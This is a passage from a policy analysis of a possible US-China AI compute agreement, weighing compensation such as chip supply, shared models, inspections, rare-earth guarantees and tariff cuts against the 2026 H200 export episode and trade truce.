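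Cloud access would be even easier to withdraw. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced its rule on Chinese customers who rent advanced chips in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It took effect on 19 November, four days after the announcement and without a vote in Congress, and restricted a service that Chinese companies had been using legally. A treaty could forbid such a change, but Beijing would need American courts or its own retaliation to enforce the treaty.

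Limits on military use, such as a ban on using AI to track missile submarines, would address a fear that chips and money cannot, but Beijing would be unlikely to detect a violation. Cuts in nuclear weapons, a concession outside AI, would be slower to reverse and easier to check. But Beijing may prefer to seek such cuts in a nuclear deal, since Trump says it has already asked for them in return for halting its own build-up.

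### Proposals to share the benefits of AI

Scher and Thiergart sketch a deal of this kind in an appendix to their study of verification. In their scenario, an American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the United States will use this AI to build a far more powerful one, and threatens war. To avoid war, the United States agrees to slow down and lets China check that it has. Inspectors work mostly in the United States because China has so little compute. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a direct share of American growth.

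Scher and Thiergart present this as a hypothetical future and leave benefit sharing out of their analysis, so they don't say how large the payments would be or what would guarantee them. The scenario also differs from a compute quota because the leader accepts most of the restrictions and may also pay. One reason Washington might pay, as the scenario shows, is that a rival with little compute can still have nuclear weapons.

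Older American models would be worth little to China now, since the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months. They would be worth more under a strict agreement. If both sides' chip stocks were frozen at 10:1, the lag could exceed two years by the earlier calculation, and a year-old American model would then be better than China's best. China would keep that gain permanently if it received the weights, whereas with online access American companies could cut it off and perhaps see what Chinese users were asking.

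Other proposals would share benefits more widely. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, asks AI companies to promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The money would go to humanity in general, so it would not repay China for a particular concession. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is closer to a bargain between governments. The United States and its allies would regulate their own AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

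That title refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Help with nuclear power gave many countries a reason to accept inspections, but India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI models have at least as many military uses as a research reactor, so American officials would probably limit what they shared.

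### How Beijing responded to the H200

American chips would be poor compensation if Beijing didn't want its companies to depend on them. The best evidence is what happened after Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

At first Beijing kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. By July it was planning to let a few of them, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy limited numbers if they could explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). Analysts described this as a way to ease a shortage of training chips while Chinese chipmakers caught up. That month Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

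The first known shipments came in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report, says that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. The American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Chips kept abroad would do less to displace Huawei's products in China and could be easier for Washington to restrict, as the November rule showed.

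AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. That many chips would equal more than half of the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The 600,000 figure may be too high. At about $30,000 each, the chips would be worth about $18 billion, but Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the three months to 25 October, and Kessler had said in July that hardly any had arrived.

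Nvidia has since stopped these shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington may have withdrawn the offer, but weak demand caused by Beijing's restrictions would explain the halt equally well.

As with its earlier ban on the H20, Beijing might have wanted to reserve customers for Huawei or to hold out for better chips. It might also have feared that Washington would cut off supplies later. A treaty that dependably guaranteed supply could ease that fear, but it would take more customers from Huawei. Beijing's demand that companies justify each foreign purchase suggests that it was at least partly trying to protect Chinese chipmakers. It relented a little when the shortage became serious, so it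 places some value on American chips.

A guarantee of chips is therefore probably worth less to the Chinese government than to Alibaba. In the worked example, Beijing needs compensation worth at least 6 points to accept the frozen ratio. If American negotiators offered chips worth 8 points to them but only 4 to Beijing, the deal would fail even if Beijing fully trusted the promise. Negotiators could add other compensation, or let China keep enough of its own chip industry to survive a cut-off. Keeping that industry would again make a breakout easier.

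### Payments that the United States might want for parity

Under parity, the United States would be the side giving up an advantage, so China would have to compensate it. Stricter inspection in China would be the most fitting compensation, because equal compute would leave the United States less time to respond to Chinese cheating. Beijing could allow more inspections in China than it asked to make in the United States. Beijing could end these inspections at any time, but it couldn't take back what the inspectors had already learned. Unlike most forms of compensation, the inspections would strengthen the cap. However, they would also expose Chinese secrets, and American senators might regard them as a minimum condition of any deal instead of a reward for accepting parity.

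China could also guarantee supplies of rare earths, the metals that American factories need for magnets and electronics. Chinese mining companies would lose nothing by selling more, but Beijing would give up its strongest means of pressure. The guarantee would have little effect on the cap, because Beijing could stop the exports as fast as Washington could stop selling chips, and Beijing has done so before. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China introduced export controls on some rare earths in April 2025, widened them that October, and then waived them for limited periods after Trump and Xi reached a truce.

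The truce between China and the United States from the end of October 2025 is the closest recent case of the two governments bargaining over technology and trade together. China suspended its wider mineral controls for a year. The United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and lowered some tariffs. In November 2026 the two sides renewed most of this for only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China's mineral waivers now last until 10 January 2027, and that China will adjust its tariffs if the United States replaces those that American courts have struck down.

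The truce has lasted because each side can still hurt the other. Neither closed a mine or a factory, so either could retaliate as soon as the other broke the truce, as China could in the worked example if it kept its chip factories. A compute quota would last for years and require one side to give up capacity, so the truce is weak evidence that a payment for a quota would hold. The two governments also used the truce mainly to suspend recent threats, which is closer to the leverage that Tollison and Willett described than to an exchange for mutual gain. On 9 November, Chinese experts quoted in the state-run *Global Times* (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*) urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage, and the rule on rented chips followed within a week.

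Chips remain the hardest issue for the United States and China to settle. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the November summit left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the truce.

The tariff deal suggests how much compensation trade terms could provide. After their September summit, the two governments proposed reciprocal tariff cuts on a $60 billion package of goods, including about $17 billion of American farm goods. An average cut of 10 percentage points would save traders about $6 billion a year at present volumes, divided between the two countries. China would need some $400 billion of chips to match America's present stock, so a package of this size would be small compensation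 for giving up parity. It could still matter in the Senate, where a treaty needs votes from farm states. As in Davis's farm talks, though in the other direction, farmers who stood to gain exports would have a reason to lobby for a deal that did not otherwise affect them.
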